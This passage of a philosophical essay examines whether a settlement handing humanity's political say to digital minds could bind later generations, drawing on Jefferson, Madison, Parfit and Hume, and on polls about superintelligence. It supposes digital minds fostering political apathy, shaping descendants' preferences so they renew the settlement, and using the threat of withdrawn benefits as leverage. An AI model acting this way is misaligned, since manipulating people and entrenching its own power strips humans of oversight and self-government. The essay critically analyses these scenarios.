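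Jefferson calculated how long a generation's decisions could last. He took a French table of 23,994 deaths and imagined a society in which that many people were born each year and died at the ages listed. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Because the population would stay the same size, adults who had no part in a decision would become the majority at the same point. Jefferson concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

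Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law does not leave later generations free enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. If the settlement continues until people vote to end it, everyone who doesn't bother to vote helps to keep it, whereas if it lapses unless people vote to renew it, indifference ends it. Digital minds good at making people lose interest in politics would therefore much prefer a right of repeal to a renewal requirement.

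Longer lives under the settlement would weaken Jefferson's rule. If everyone died at 80, half of the adults alive today would be dead in about 30 years. If everyone died at 1,000, this would take about 490 years, and someone born just after the signing would be nearly 490 at the first renewal. A fixed term, or a vote whenever new adults became a majority of some set size, would serve people born after the signing better.

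Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that regular expiry would breed factions, lower the value of property and risk a period with no government. He also argued that the living owe something to the dead, who leave improvements as well as burdens. For example, a debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits people born long afterwards. He thought later generations should not have to pay more than they received.

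Digital minds could use this argument, since the great-grandchildren would inherit enormous wealth and would only have to stay out of politics in return. But Madison was weighing debts against advances, both matters of money. It is much less clear that a person can owe her ancestors her right to take part in governing, however much they left her.

Madison also argued that society cannot function without tacit consent. Majority rule rests on an agreement, and if newcomers do not tacitly accept it, each person who comes of age must agree expressly or reopen every law. This is a problem for Jefferson, whose 19-year rule still lets majorities bind minorities and binds people who come of age between renewals. But society's need for tacit consent does not make that consent genuine, and Hume's passenger is still not free to leave the ship even if it needs a crew.

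### People who would not otherwise exist

The great-grandchildren may have no complaint for another reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that if your parents had conceived a child a month or so earlier or later, that child would have been someone else. Large policies change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two they change who exists. Parfit imagined a society that uses up its resources, raising living standards for a while but greatly lowering them later. The later people have lives worth living, and they would never have been born if the society had conserved its resources, so the choice seems to be worse for nobody. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

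The settlement would have the same effect. If a great-grandchild complained that the signers gave away her say, its defenders would reply that without the settlement she would not have existed, and that her life is very good. Parfit responded to this kind of problem by looking for moral principles that do not depend on harm to particular people. Under such principles, signing could be wrong if, without the settlement, different people would have been born who had a say and lived better lives than hers. Judging that requires deciding how much a say contributes to a good life, which is what the signers and refusers disagree about.

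Another response is that someone can wrong a person without making her worse off overall. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract and may be glad to be alive, but whoever keeps the child as a slave still wrongs the child every day. Likewise, whatever the signers did, the great-grandchild can object to what the digital minds are doing now. The digital minds could share power with her tomorrow without affecting whether she was born.

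Parfit considered the idea that people not yet born have rights which others violate, and answered that someone glad to be alive might waive them. But if digital minds had raised that person, the waiver would prove little, because they would have shaped it. Similarly, Hume noticed that people at first obey a usurper out of fear, but later willingly accept his family because it has ruled for so long.

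In any renewal vote, counting the great-grandchildren's votes means the settlement can produce the approval that renews it, but excluding their votes because the settlement shaped them denies them a say again. It is better to count the votes and protect the conditions under which people form their views.

### Renewal, trustees and preserved alternatives

Contented people would gladly renew the settlement, and others might renew it because they feared what would happen if it expired, which is a new form of Madison's worry. If hospitals would close and pensions would stop on the day it lapsed, hardly anyone would vote against renewal. The benefits could continue after humanity's surrender of its say expired, but digital minds might refuse to provide them indefinitely in exchange for authority they held only temporarily.

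Trustees could speak for people not yet born. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot veto them. Hungary created a more powerful ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but within a few years a new constitution reduced the office to a deputy's post. So trustees need protection from the living people who appoint and pay them. Trustees would also have to know what to protect. Since the settlement would itself change what future people want, it would be safer for them to defend what people would need to pursue almost any later preference, such as honest records, independent schools and a way out of the settlement.

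That is a reason to preserve alternatives. Part of humanity could live outside the settlement, with its own government and enough resources to last. People raised inside could visit, see what it was like to have a say, and move there if they wanted. Some distant resources could also stay unclaimed until more people had a chance to decide. Children raised outside would have preferences shaped by their upbringing too, perhaps including a suspicion of digital minds, but each group could compare its way of life with the other's.

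Waiting also has drawbacks. Someone with an incurable disease might die before humanity finished deliberating, and no later vote could compensate her. Preserving alternatives is fairest when humanity delays surrendering power but people still receive the benefits in the meantime, if the digital minds will agree to that.

### Public consent to building superintelligence

Campaigners already make a version of this argument about the AI systems that companies are trying to build. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build systems far more capable than people, because the decision is momentous and irreversible. In *The choice before us*, he adds that holding back keeps the choice open, since people could still go further after a global dialogue. Rost reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's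 explicit consent as an impermissible imposition, and Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) calls it tyranny.

AI companies might answer that nobody held a world vote on electricity or the internet, and that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots by choice. The second point resembles Locke's claim that someone who travels on a highway tacitly consents to the government. Using a chatbot to write a letter shows a willingness to use that chatbot, but under Simmons's conditions it would not count as agreement to superintelligence. The comparison with earlier inventions is stronger, though it weakens if superintelligence could permanently take decisions out of human hands, which electricity could not. A ban would also be imposed on people who would have benefited from superintelligence, although later generations could lift it.

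The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures, about one for every 60,000 people alive. The statement does not define strong buy-in, which could mean a majority in the United States, a majority in every country or near-unanimity.

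The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, also reports a national US poll that the institute commissioned. In the poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, some of whom may have been undecided or content with a regulated race. In a 2026 Pew survey cited by Truthdig, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse. Truthdig infers that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise, but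 people can worry about a technology and still want it.

A good poll can show how opinion divides on one question at one time. With a random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 64% is probably within about three points of the true figure. The wording of the question may shift the result by more than that, and a poll of Americans represents only about 4% of humanity. If a company or a digital mind claims that people have already agreed, a poll can also show that they haven't.

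A poll cannot give consent. People who answer a pollster do not authorize anything, cannot bargain over the terms and may not have thought about the question before. A column in the Daily Maverick, *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, therefore calls for a referendum on technologies that affect everyone. A referendum would give people notice, a campaign and a result that counts as a decision. The losing side would still face the problems of majority rule, and there is no world electorate to vote in one. Acting on an accurate forecast of the result instead of holding a vote would bypass the recognized procedures through which people can challenge a decision, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues.

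Today's polls may be more useful as a record of earlier wishes, although chatbots and recommender systems have already influenced those wishes somewhat. If support for handing over control rose from a few per cent to 90% over thirty years, the old polls could not show whether people had learned something or been steered, but they would at least give later generations a reason to ask.
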